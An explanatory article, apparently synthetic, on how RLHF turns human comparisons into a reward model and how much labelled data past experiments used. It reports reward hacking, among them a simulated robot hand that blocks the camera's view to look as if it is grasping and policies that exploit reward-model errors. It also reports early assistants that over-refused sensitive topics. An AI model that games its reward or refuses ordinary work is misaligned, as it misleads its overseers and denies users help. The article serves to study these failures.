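# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how much labelled data it needs and how its reward signal can be flawed

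## How human comparisons become a reward signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on human judgements of their outputs. People pick the better of two outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those choices to score any output. The AI system is then trained to produce outputs that score highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the modern form of the method, using video games and simulated robots. OpenAI later applied it to language models, and it became widely known in 2022 through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists it as one of three kinds of training that follow a language model's initial training on text. The other two are imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics.

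Reinforcement learning from human feedback saves labour because people judge a limited number of outputs and don't have to write or grade every example the system trains on. But the system trains on a score learned from those judgements, including the score's mistakes. It is still unclear how few judgements are enough, or whether more or better ones would remove the mistakes.

### Right answers and scores

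Supervised learning needs a right answer for every example. A program learns to recognise cats, for instance, from photographs with correct labels. Language models learn from text in the same way, except that the right answers are already in the text. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the right answer is the token that actually follows. Training still works token by token when people write example answers for a model to imitate. It makes the model more likely to produce that particular text, but doesn't take into account that a different answer might have been just as good, or that another would have been very bad.

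Reinforcement learning needs only a score for the model's own attempts. The model's policy is the rule by which it chooses outputs, the reward is the score, and a rollout is one scored attempt. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Without being told when to switch the heater on, it starts by switching at random, and training makes the choices that led to reward more probable. For a language model, the prompt corresponds to the room temperature and the answer to the switching, and the score usually comes once, at the end of the answer.

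Most of what people want from a robot or a chatbot is harder to write as a reward than the thermostat's one line. Christiano and colleagues give the example of scrambling an egg, where it is unclear what function of a robot's sensor readings would measure success. A designer's rough substitute may reward behaviour that nobody wanted. Christiano and colleagues judged it prohibitively expensive to have a person score the behaviour directly, because the reinforcement learning systems of the time needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They used a reward model to try to cut the human feedback needed by several orders of magnitude.

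### The procedure, step by step

Most later accounts follow the version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The paper describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which predicted text, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that followed instructions. About 40 contractors supplied the human data.

The first step, which is optional, is to train the model to imitate demonstrations, which are example answers written by people. Christiano and colleagues did without them. Language models benefit from demonstrations because, after their initial training, they tend to continue a question instead of answering it. Imitating demonstrations trains them to answer. Lambert gives an example of a model that has had only the initial training, Llama 3.1 405B Base, completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It gives the right name,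 then continues with the governor of Florida and an international convention on plant varieties.

Next, the model produces several answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed each contractor between four and nine answers at a time. Each ranking gives one comparison for every pair of answers, which records the answer the contractor judged better. Four answers yield six comparisons and nine yield thirty-six, minus any ties, which the team dropped.

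The reward model is then trained on the comparisons. For InstructGPT, the team took a smaller language model, with 6 billion parameters, and replaced its final layer. Given a prompt and an answer, the model outputs a single number, the reward, instead of a next token.

Policy training comes last and involves no people. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusts the policy in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole cycle can repeat, with new comparisons of the improved policy's answers, a new reward model and more policy training. However, Ouyang and colleagues note that most of their comparisons came from models trained only on demonstrations. Their reward model therefore learned largely from earlier models' answers rather than from the kind it later had to score.

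### From a choice to a number

A comparison gives a direction and no amount: this answer is better than that one. Reinforcement learning needs a number. The bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden score, and that the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a person will prefer one output to the other:

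P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the reward model gives answer A a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1, the gap is 1. Since 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) is 0.73, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. A gap of 3 would raise the prediction to 95%, and a gap of 0 would lower it to 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the odds of a win.

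Training fits the reward model by minimising a loss, a number that is large when the predictions are bad. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person chose A in the example, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the person chose B, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training narrows the gap between the two scores or reverses it. If people pick A in 73 out of 100 such cases, the best-fitting gap is about 1. If they always pick A, a wider gap always fits better, so something other than the formula has to stop the gap from growing without limit.

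The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so rewards of 102 and 101 would fit the labels as well as 2 and 1. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting all rewards until the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0. The labels also don't determine how scores on different prompts relate, because people compare answers to the same prompt. Answers to two different prompts can therefore both score 2 without being equally good.

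The formula implies that mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap in scores grows, but tired people still make mistakes when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that one choice in ten is random, which lowers the 73% in the example to 71%. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) raise a more basic doubt in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. The formula suits games, where each player meets many opponents, but they find it unclear why it should also suit answers that people compare only sparsely. An answer is typically compared only with the handful of others sampled for its prompt, so its score is meaningful beyond that handful only if the neural network learns what winning answers have in common.

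### The penalty for moving too far

Policy training could simply maximise the reward model's score. In practice it maximises the score minus a penalty:

reward(x, y) − β × log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y | x) the probability that the current policy gives the answer, and π₀(y | x) the probability that the starting policy gave it. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The constant β is the penalty per nat, which Ouyang and colleagues set at 0.02. If training has made every token in a 200-token answer 28% more probable, the logarithms add up to about 50 nats and the penalty is about one point of reward, enough to cancel the advantage that answer A had over answer B.

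The penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point because the reward model learned from answers similar to the starting policy's, and its scores are less reliable for answers that differ more. This limits overoptimisation, the stage of training at which the reward model's score still rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls. In early experiments without a penalty, language models often began producing nonsense that scored well. However, a high β also limits how much the policy can improve. The penalty does not solve every problem. InstructGPT became somewhat worse at standard reading-comprehension tests during policy training, and raising β a hundredfold on the smallest model lowered the reward without eliminating the decline. Mixing ordinary text from the initial training back in worked better.

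### Demonstrations, comparisons and rollouts

Statements about how much data RLHF needs often conflate quantities that take very different amounts of human time to produce. InstructGPT has a separate figure for each.

| Quantity | Where it comes from | What it trains | Amount for InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A person writes an answer | The starting policy, by imitation | About 13,000 prompts |
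| Comparison | A person ranks answers from the model | The reward model | About 33,000 prompts, with 6 to 36 pairs each before ties |
| Rollout | The policy writes an answer and the reward model scores it | The policy, by reinforcement learning | About 256,000 per model, on 31,000 prompts |

The number of comparisons can overstate how much information they contain. Thirty-three thousand rankings make between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many answers each contractor saw, but the pairs within a ranking overlap heavily because someone who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. A full ranking of nine answers yields thirty-six pairs but carries at most as much information as eighteen or nineteen independent yes-or-no answers. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as separate data, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting the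 quirks of its training examples and predicting new choices less well. They had to process each prompt's pairs as one unit instead.

A reward model saves labels because it can keep scoring answers after people have stopped. For InstructGPT, the saving within one training run was smaller than the usual description of the method suggests. There were about eight rollouts for every ranking, but contractors read four to nine answers for each ranking. They read between 130,000 and 300,000 answers in all, roughly as many as the policy wrote in one run. The gain came from using one reward model to train six models, in three sizes, each with and without the extra ordinary text. Together these produced some 1.5 million rollouts. The team also used the reward model's scores to choose among versions of the models trained on demonstrations. The saving was much larger in the 2017 work, where people gave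 feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. How much labour a reward model saves depends on how many attempts the policy needs and how often the developers can reuse the reward model.

Fitting the reward model is supervised learning, since every comparison comes with a right answer, the choice the person made. RLHF asks people an easier question, which of two outputs they prefer, and then uses reinforcement learning to turn their answers into behaviour. Like any supervised model, the reward model can go wrong on inputs unlike those it trained on.

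### The argument and its premises

The case for the method, and the worry about it, rest on a few claims that can be true or false separately:

1. For many tasks, people can judge an output more easily than they can produce a good one.
2. A reward model that has learned from a modest number of judgements can predict the judgements people would make on new outputs.
3. Policy training maximises the reward model's score, and never consults the judgement that the score stands for.

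The saving depends on the first two claims. The third means that training tends to push the model toward outputs that are scored too highly.

Judging a behaviour seems clearly easier than producing it in some cases. Christiano and colleagues point to robots with many joints and very non-human bodies, which a person could hardly steer through a task but can easily watch succeed or fail. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course that people and models can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they can write the better one. But easy judgements can still be inaccurate. Someone who quickly picks the more persuasive of two wrong proofs supplies a label that favours persuasion.

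*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) argues that as labels accumulate, a reward model's errors should shrink faster than a policy's would, because predicting a label is usually simpler than generating text. The paper treats this as a premise of the approach and does not prove it. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) raises a reason for doubt, which is that a reward model contains no information that was missing from the comparisons and may lose some. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and fits the policy to the comparisons directly, yet the strongest results tend to come from training a reward model first and then using reinforcement learning. Of the explanations the paper examined in theory and experiment, it found most support for one based on checking answers being easier than generating them. Where a simple rule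 can tell good answers from bad, the reward model learns that rule easily, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that do well by it. If this explanation is right, the benefit should shrink on tasks where recognising a good answer takes about as much skill as writing one.

Chaudhari and colleagues also give the main reason for pessimism, which is that labels cover a minute fraction of what a model might write. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size they cite for the LLaMA models, there are about 10^45 possible ten-token answers. Countless reward functions agree with every label but disagree elsewhere, and almost all of them are wrong. The same arithmetic applies to every model that learns from text, and many of those generalise well, so sparse coverage alone doesn't show that a reward model will fail. Unlike an ordinary classifier, however, a reward model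 in RLHF scores answers from a policy that is being trained to raise those scores, so answers it overrates turn up far more often than they would by chance.

Training maximises the score by definition, since the score is what the objective contains. The score is a proxy reward, meaning it stands in for what people want. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward that training gives and the outcome people want. Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns high reward in a way its designers did not want. Lambert notes that developers often check a reward model by how accurately it predicts comparisons, although they care about the policy it will produce. He calls such accuracy a proxy for a proxy.

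### Where a flaw can enter

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) groups the method's faults by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model, or the policy.

Human feedback can be wrong before a reward model is trained on it. People get tired, and being paid per task encourages them to hurry. They may also lack the information to judge. In one case that Casper and colleagues cite, people judged from flat images whether a simulated robot hand was grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same as reaching for it. The instructions people receive also affect their feedback. When contractors labelled the training data for InstructGPT, OpenAI had them put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation,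 it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what it really cared about. Even a reward model that learned perfectly from the training labels would therefore have put helpfulness first.

The reward model can also go wrong when every label is honest. Casper and colleagues construct a case in which output A is always worth 1 to the evaluator, while output B is worth 10 but the evaluator notices its value only 40% of the time and otherwise rates it 0. The evaluator therefore chooses A in 60% of comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a reward about 0.4 higher than B's. Yet even counting only the value the evaluator notices, B is worth 4 on average, compared with 1 for A. The error arises because each comparison records which output was preferred but not by how much. Similarly, when annotators disagree, giving each answer a single score treats the minority's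 view as noise and favours the majority's.

A policy can be flawed even if its reward is correct. It may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward during training, and keep pursuing it in use, when the two no longer occur together. Reinforcement learning also pushes a policy towards giving its highest-scoring answer every time, which is useful when one answer is best but a drawback when people want variety.

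Casper and colleagues class some of these problems as tractable within RLHF and others as fundamental, meaning that a full solution would need a different method or further safeguards. They count careless labelling as tractable. The fundamental problems include people's inability to judge very difficult work and the tendency of reward models to generalise badly even from correct labels. They acknowledge that the distinction isn't sharp. It still matters to anyone paying for labels, because more labels from the same people under the same instructions can make a reward model's predictions more accurate but won't correct a fault in the instructions.

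Errors in the reward model and gaps in the comparison data can also reinforce each other. When developers collect new comparisons during training, people compare outputs that the current policy generates. Features that the reward model overrates become more common in those outputs, and features that it underrates disappear, until people no longer see the alternatives that would have exposed the error. Keeping the old comparisons avoids this loop, but the reward model then scores outputs unlike those it was trained on. Developers therefore have to collect new comparisons often enough to keep the policy from moving to outputs that the reward model scores unreliably, but not so often that they waste labels.

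## Experiments that trained on real human comparisons

To test how few comparisons are enough, researchers need a way to tell whether the trained system does what people wanted. In games and robot simulations, they can use the score that the designers wrote. In most of their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues hid this score during training and used it afterwards to check the result. Later experiments with language models used far more comparisons but had no such score.

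### Robots and Atari games

The 2017 agents (the systems in training) began by acting at random, without demonstrations or earlier training. The team blacked out the score display in the Atari games. They also let a robot's run continue after it fell over, because ending it early would have revealed part of the goal. The agents had to learn the goal from contractors, who watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and picked the one in which better things happened. Contractors could also call a tie or say they couldn't tell.

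On eight robotics tasks, 700 comparisons per task brought the agents close to what reinforcement learning achieved with the real score. To see how much human error mattered, the team also trained agents on comparisons that a program computed from the score. Human comparisons were between half as efficient and equally efficient, depending on the task, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where they worked better. The team had asked contractors on that task to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which helped the agent more than the official score's bonus for staying upright. However, the team ran each task only once with human comparisons and five times with computed ones, so small differences between the two may be due to chance.

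Contractors compared 5,500 pairs of clips for each of the seven Atari games. Each clip covered 25 steps, so they saw at most 275,000 of the agent's 50 million steps of play (0.55%), or about five hours out of more than 900.

The results varied by game. In Pong and the shooting game BeamRider, even 3,300 computed comparisons brought agents close to the performance they reached with the real score. In Space Invaders and Breakout, agents improved a lot but never matched that performance, even with computed comparisons. In Q*bert, where the player hops between blocks to change their colour, the agent trained on computed comparisons eventually came close, but the one trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. The team suspected that short clips of Q*bert are hard to follow. In the racing game Enduro, agents did better with human comparisons than with the real score. An agent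 that explores at random rarely overtakes a car, so it learns little from the score, but contractors favoured any progress towards overtaking.

The team then tried behaviours for which no score existed. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time from about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from another 800, and an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300, although changes in the background confused it. The method was meant for cases like these, but the evidence is weaker because the researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged the results by watching videos.

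The number of comparisons needed also depended on what people compared. On the robotics tasks, single frames would have required many more comparisons than clips for the same result. The team also tried to save labels by asking people about pairs on which several reward models disagreed. On some tasks, this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

### Comparisons go stale

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered. When they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training instead of throughout, the agents did poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

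This probably happens because an agent early in training misses the ball constantly in Pong and almost never scores. Early clips therefore provide plenty of evidence that missing is bad but little evidence that scoring is good. Once the agent learns to stop missing, its play consists of long rallies, which hardly appeared in those clips, and the reward model gets no new comparisons showing that winning a rally is better than prolonging it.

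The comparisons in this test came from the real score, so careless labelling can't explain the failure. A shortage of labels can't explain it either, because a similar number spread over the whole run worked well. A small set of correct labels can thus be enough for the policy that produced the clips but too small once training has changed that policy.

The full method therefore kept collecting comparisons, though at a falling rate. On the robotics tasks, a quarter of them were of the untrained agent's behaviour, and the rest were collected during training. On Atari, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new ones would carry enough weight. By the end of a run with 5,500 comparisons, it had discarded the first 2,500.

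Language models have the same problem. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic trained a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. For about five weeks, the team retrained its reward models and policies roughly weekly and had crowdworkers compare answers from the new policies. Comparisons of outputs from the current policy, or a closely related one, are called on-policy data.

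To check that fresh comparisons helped for reasons other than their number, the team trained two assistants on about 44,000 comparisons each, with identical settings. One set came entirely from the project's first model. The other came in equal parts from the first model, from answers that an early reward model had picked as the best of several (usually 16), and from policies already trained by reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture. This is good evidence that the source of the comparisons matters, but it doesn't completely isolate the effect of freshness. Bai and colleagues note that the pool of crowdworkers changed during the project and that their work probably improved, so they may also have judged the later comparisons better.

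Newer comparisons are also harder to learn from. The team's final reward model predicted people's choices 74% of the time on answers from the first model, 70% on the best-of-several answers and 67% on answers from the later policies. As a policy improves, both answers in a pair tend to be good, so the reward model has a smaller difference to detect.

Meta followed a similar routine for the chat models it described in *Llama 2* (2023). It collected comparisons in weekly batches, gathered new ones on the latest model before each round of training, and trained five successive versions this way. It also kept using public comparisons of other models' answers because it found no sign that they did harm. Meta trained its third version only on the best answers sampled from the second, and the model became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta addressed this by adding the best answers from earlier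 versions.

A label set can also have gaps from the start. For the harmlessness part of its data, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke the assistant and choose the more harmful of two replies, and the conversation continued from the reply they chose. Beyond the first turn, the data therefore contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. As in Pong, the labels covered what to avoid much better than what to do instead. Many early policies gave exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed this problem.

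### From 65,000 comparisons to more than a million

Experiments with language models used many more labels. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They first trained the models to imitate about 117,000 summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, then collected 64,832 comparisons. Policy training used a million rollouts, about 15 per comparison.

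People preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons, to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the gain came from length, because the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their results by about five percentage points, but people still preferred summaries from a model with 6.7 billion parameters about 65% of the time. The models also summarised news articles well without any training on news. Most of the comparisons behind these results were not on-policy, since a little under a quarter included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, according to the team's list of sources.

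Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on the range of tasks OpenAI's customers asked for, rather than on a single task. Labellers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT to a model trained only on demonstrations 73% of the time. The team also trained two versions of GPT-3, each on about a million examples from a different public collection of language tasks. Both did slightly worse than the model trained on OpenAI's roughly 13,000 demonstration prompts. Those prompts were more useful despite being far fewer, because customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming, while the public examples were mostly tasks that a program can grade easily, such as classification.

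Anthropic used about 162,000 comparisons to train its assistant, 118,000 on helpfulness and 44,000 on harmlessness. Instead of training on demonstrations first, it started from a model trained to behave as if its prompt always included example conversations. Crowdworkers preferred the assistant's answers to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues warn against expecting the same on real-world tasks.

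Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons and 27,540 demonstrations. It stopped collecting demonstrations after a check of 180 examples suggested that the model's answers were often as good as the ones people wrote, and it put more of its annotation effort into comparisons. Its reward models were still becoming more accurate as it collected more comparisons.

| Work | Human comparisons | Demonstrations | What the system had to do |
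|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 700 per robotics task, 5,500 per Atari game | None | One behaviour at a time |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 | About 117,000 summaries by Reddit users | Summarise posts |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Rankings on about 33,000 prompts | About 13,000 prompts | Follow customers' instructions |
| Bai and colleagues | About 162,000 | None, apart from example conversations in a prompt | Hold open-ended conversations |
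| *Llama 2* | 1,418,091 | 27,540 | Hold open-ended conversations |

Published counts for the same dataset sometimes differ. *Llama 2* lists 176,625 comparisons for OpenAI's summarisation data, almost three times as many as Stiennon and colleagues report. The public release also contains data from the evaluations, which may explain the difference.

The counts grew partly because the tasks became broader and partly because each additional comparison adds less than the one before. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons and found that each doubling raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. If that trend continued on the same task, going from 65,000 comparisons to Meta's 1.4 million would add only about five points. Doubling the size of the reward model added more, about 1.8 points, and required no additional labels. Bai and colleagues also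 found that accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of the data.

### When optimisation made summaries worse

A more accurate reward model still has errors that policy training can exploit. Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect by training policies with different KL penalties against one of their earlier reward models. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the ones Reddit users had written.

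With light optimisation, people liked the summaries more, as the reward model predicted. With further optimisation, people's actual preferences diverged from the predictions, and the summaries got worse. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. One of these policies had moved 250 nats from its starting point, while the two policies behind the paper's main results had moved only 14 and 18 nats. The team could detect and avoid this decline, but they had to collect more human judgements to find where it began.

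The learned reward was still a better guide to quality than ROUGE, the usual automatic measure, which counts word overlap with a reference summary. When the team chose the best of many summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they used the reward model.

Bai and colleagues looked for the same problem without collecting new labels. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against one of them. Both reward models gave similar scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that model. The test can miss errors that both reward models share, such as a preference for confident but wrong answers that crowdworkers had chosen throughout the data.

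### Is reinforcement learning what saves the labels?

None of the experiments above directly tests whether reinforcement learning needs fewer labels than imitation, though they are often taken to show that it does. A fair test would give two groups of labellers the same number of hours, one to write demonstrations and the other to make comparisons, and then compare the resulting models. Stiennon and colleagues considered this but decided it would be too expensive. InstructGPT's 73% win rate over imitation doesn't show that reinforcement learning needs fewer labels, because InstructGPT was trained on the same demonstrations as the imitation model plus tens of thousands of rankings.

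There is also evidence that much of the improvement credited to reinforcement learning comes from the reward model. A developer can use a reward model without any reinforcement learning, by sampling several answers and keeping the one that scores highest. In the summarisation experiments, people judged summaries chosen this way to be about as good as those from a policy trained with reinforcement learning that had the same average reward. Meta used a similar method through the fourth of its five rounds, sampling several answers to each prompt and training the chat model to imitate the one the reward model scored highest. It added proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, only after that.

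In both cases, it is the reward model that reduces the number of labels needed. Reinforcement learning is one way to use its scores, and its practical advantage is that the finished policy needs to generate only one answer per prompt.

A stronger challenge is that a language model may need very few labels of any kind. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, trained Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations, with no comparisons and no reinforcement learning. They had people compare its answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts. The table shows how often people found LIMA's answer better or equally good.

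| Compared with | LIMA's answer better or equally good |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's DaVinci003, trained with RLHF | 65% |
| Google's Bard | 58% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 46% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | 43% |

Zhou and colleagues explain the result with their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. LIMA's 1,000 examples contained no conversations of more than one turn, and 45% of its replies in longer conversations were excellent. In an experiment that fits the hypothesis especially well, adding 30 example conversations raised that to 76%. Thirty examples are unlikely to have taught the model how conversation works, so it had probably learned most of that already.

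The 2017 agents had no pretraining and needed 5,500 comparisons and 50 million steps of practice to learn one Atari game. LIMA, a pretrained model, could plan a trip or write a comedy routine after training on 1,000 examples. This contrast is evidence that pretraining plays a large role, but it doesn't measure that role, because the experiments also differ in task, label type and model size.

LIMA's win rate over DaVinci003 is also weaker evidence about RLHF than it appears. The two systems started from different pretrained models, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test what training LIMA on comparisons would have added. LIMA's training data also contain human preferences that the count of 1,000 examples leaves out, because many people had already judged some of the answers before the researchers selected them. Four hundred of the examples came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange,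 where the team took highly rated questions and used the top answer only if its score was at least 10. Another 150 came from highly upvoted posts on Reddit.

A small training set also leaves unusual cases uncovered. LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations taught it the format of a helpful answer, but only 13 of them dealt with toxic or malicious requests, and it learned much less reliably when to refuse. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When asked what to slip into the food of a neighbour's barking dog to make it sleep, LIMA recommended a drug and explained how to give it.

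### More labels or more prompts

Developers can add comparisons or other labels to train the reward model, and unlabelled prompts to train the policy. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested both in *Does RLHF Scale?* and got different results for each.

For the reward model, they used 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each, and every solution was labelled correct or incorrect. They judged each reward model by having it pick the best of 4 or 64 new solutions. Performance kept improving with more data, and for the same total number of solutions, adding questions helped more than adding solutions per question. With 40 solutions per question, performance rose almost in a straight line with the number of questions. This agrees with LIMA on the value of variety. In experiments with a smaller model, Zhou and colleagues used up to sixteen times as many demonstrations from a single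 source, and the quality of the answers, as graded by ChatGPT, stayed level.

Adding prompts to policy training did much less. Hou and colleagues collected more than 200,000 prompts and tracked a nine-billion-parameter policy as it trained on them. Its reward rose steadily, but its results on mathematics and programming tests improved quickly at first and then barely improved further. They suggest that errors in the reward model may be the cause. Larger policies also gained less with the same reward model. The average improvement on reasoning tests was 4.4% for the nine-billion-parameter policy and 1.9% for one with 200 billion.

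*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that raising the share of newly collected training prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% noticeably lowered overall performance. The paper's explanation is that good training prompts are scarce, so a larger collection contains more poor ones.

More human comparisons may still be useful despite these two results. The extra prompts carried no human judgements, so they trained the policy further against the same reward model without correcting that model's errors. The encouraging result for reward-model data, however, comes from mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, and it may not hold for human preferences. On a test of general chat quality, Hou and colleagues got better policies from a smaller reward model than from a larger one, and they suspect that the larger one had fitted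 noise in the preference data.

### Who judges the result

Most of the language-model experiments measured success the same way they collected training labels, by asking people which answer they preferred. Ouyang and colleagues also tested InstructGPT with labellers who had produced none of the training data, and these new labellers preferred it to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones. The model had therefore learned more than the quirks of about 40 contractors, but the test can't reveal mistakes that most people make.

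Bai and colleagues describe one such mistake, in which their crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work. If people reward invented links during both training and evaluation, the reward and the win rate go up while the answers get less truthful. The 2017 experiments could have caught an error like this with the game's score, but language-model studies can do so only for parts of what people want. For example, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of answers to tasks that should have relied only on the supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This measure doesn't depend on whether people liked the answer overall, but it covers only one kind of mistake.

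Whether a number of labels is small also depends on what it is compared with. The 5,500 comparisons for an Atari game covered about half a percent of the agent's play, but people still had to make 5,500 decisions about a single game. The 64,832 comparisons of summaries were few next to a million rollouts, but labellers had to judge about 130,000 summaries to make them. Meta's 1.4 million comparisons are about 1,400 times LIMA's 1,000 examples, but choosing between two answers is different work from writing one, and LIMA took most of its answers from websites where people had already written them.

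## Experiments in which a model stands in for the human judge

Stiennon and colleagues found the point at which further optimisation made their summaries worse, but they needed people to judge summaries from every policy they tested. Mapping that decline for many reward models and many stages of training would take far more judgements. A cheaper design replaces the people with a large reward model. Researchers treat its score as the truth and call it the gold reward. This gold model labels pairs of answers, a smaller reward model learns from the labels, and the policy trains on the smaller model's score, the proxy reward. Scoring an answer with the gold model costs almost nothing, so researchers can compare the two rewards at every step of training.

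Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their gold model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they held back a tenth for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold model always labelled the answer it scored higher as the better one, so the labels contained no careless mistakes. Any gap between the two rewards came from what the proxy had failed to learn.

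### How the gold reward rises and falls

The team optimised against each proxy by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With both methods, the gold reward first rose along with the proxy reward, then fell while the proxy reward kept rising.

One of the paper's prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten sampled answers, the one with the highest proxy reward was "A sponge", which is correct. Out of a hundred, it was a sentence about a tornado. The proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

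Two formulas describe those averages. R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α measures how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β measures how soon the proxy's errors outweigh the gain. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher.

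Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold reward then peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. The gain at the peak is 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of samples, so each value of d also determines the number of samples.

| Samples per prompt | KL divergence | Gain in gold reward |
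|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 1 nat | 0.8 |
| About 1,400 | 6.25 nats | 1.25 |
| About 24 million | 16 nats | 0.8 |
| About 200 billion | 25 nats | 0 |

With these invented values, 24 million samples would give no better result than six. Few developers could generate enough samples to overshoot that far with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced, and the distance from the initial policy grows as training continues.

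Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same change in gold reward, so equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal optimisation across the two methods. When Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy reward instead, the results were much more similar, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

The formulas were fitted to data and not derived from theory, but the best-of-n formula also held beyond the data used to choose it. The team chose it using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to 60,000. They attribute the eventual fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, since simple random noise in the proxy would only make the gold reward rise more slowly.

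An imperfect proxy doesn't have to produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm. The paper also cites an analysis in which quality can improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. Which of these happens depends on whether the proxy overrates the kinds of answer that optimisation makes more common.

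### Labels, model size and the KL penalty

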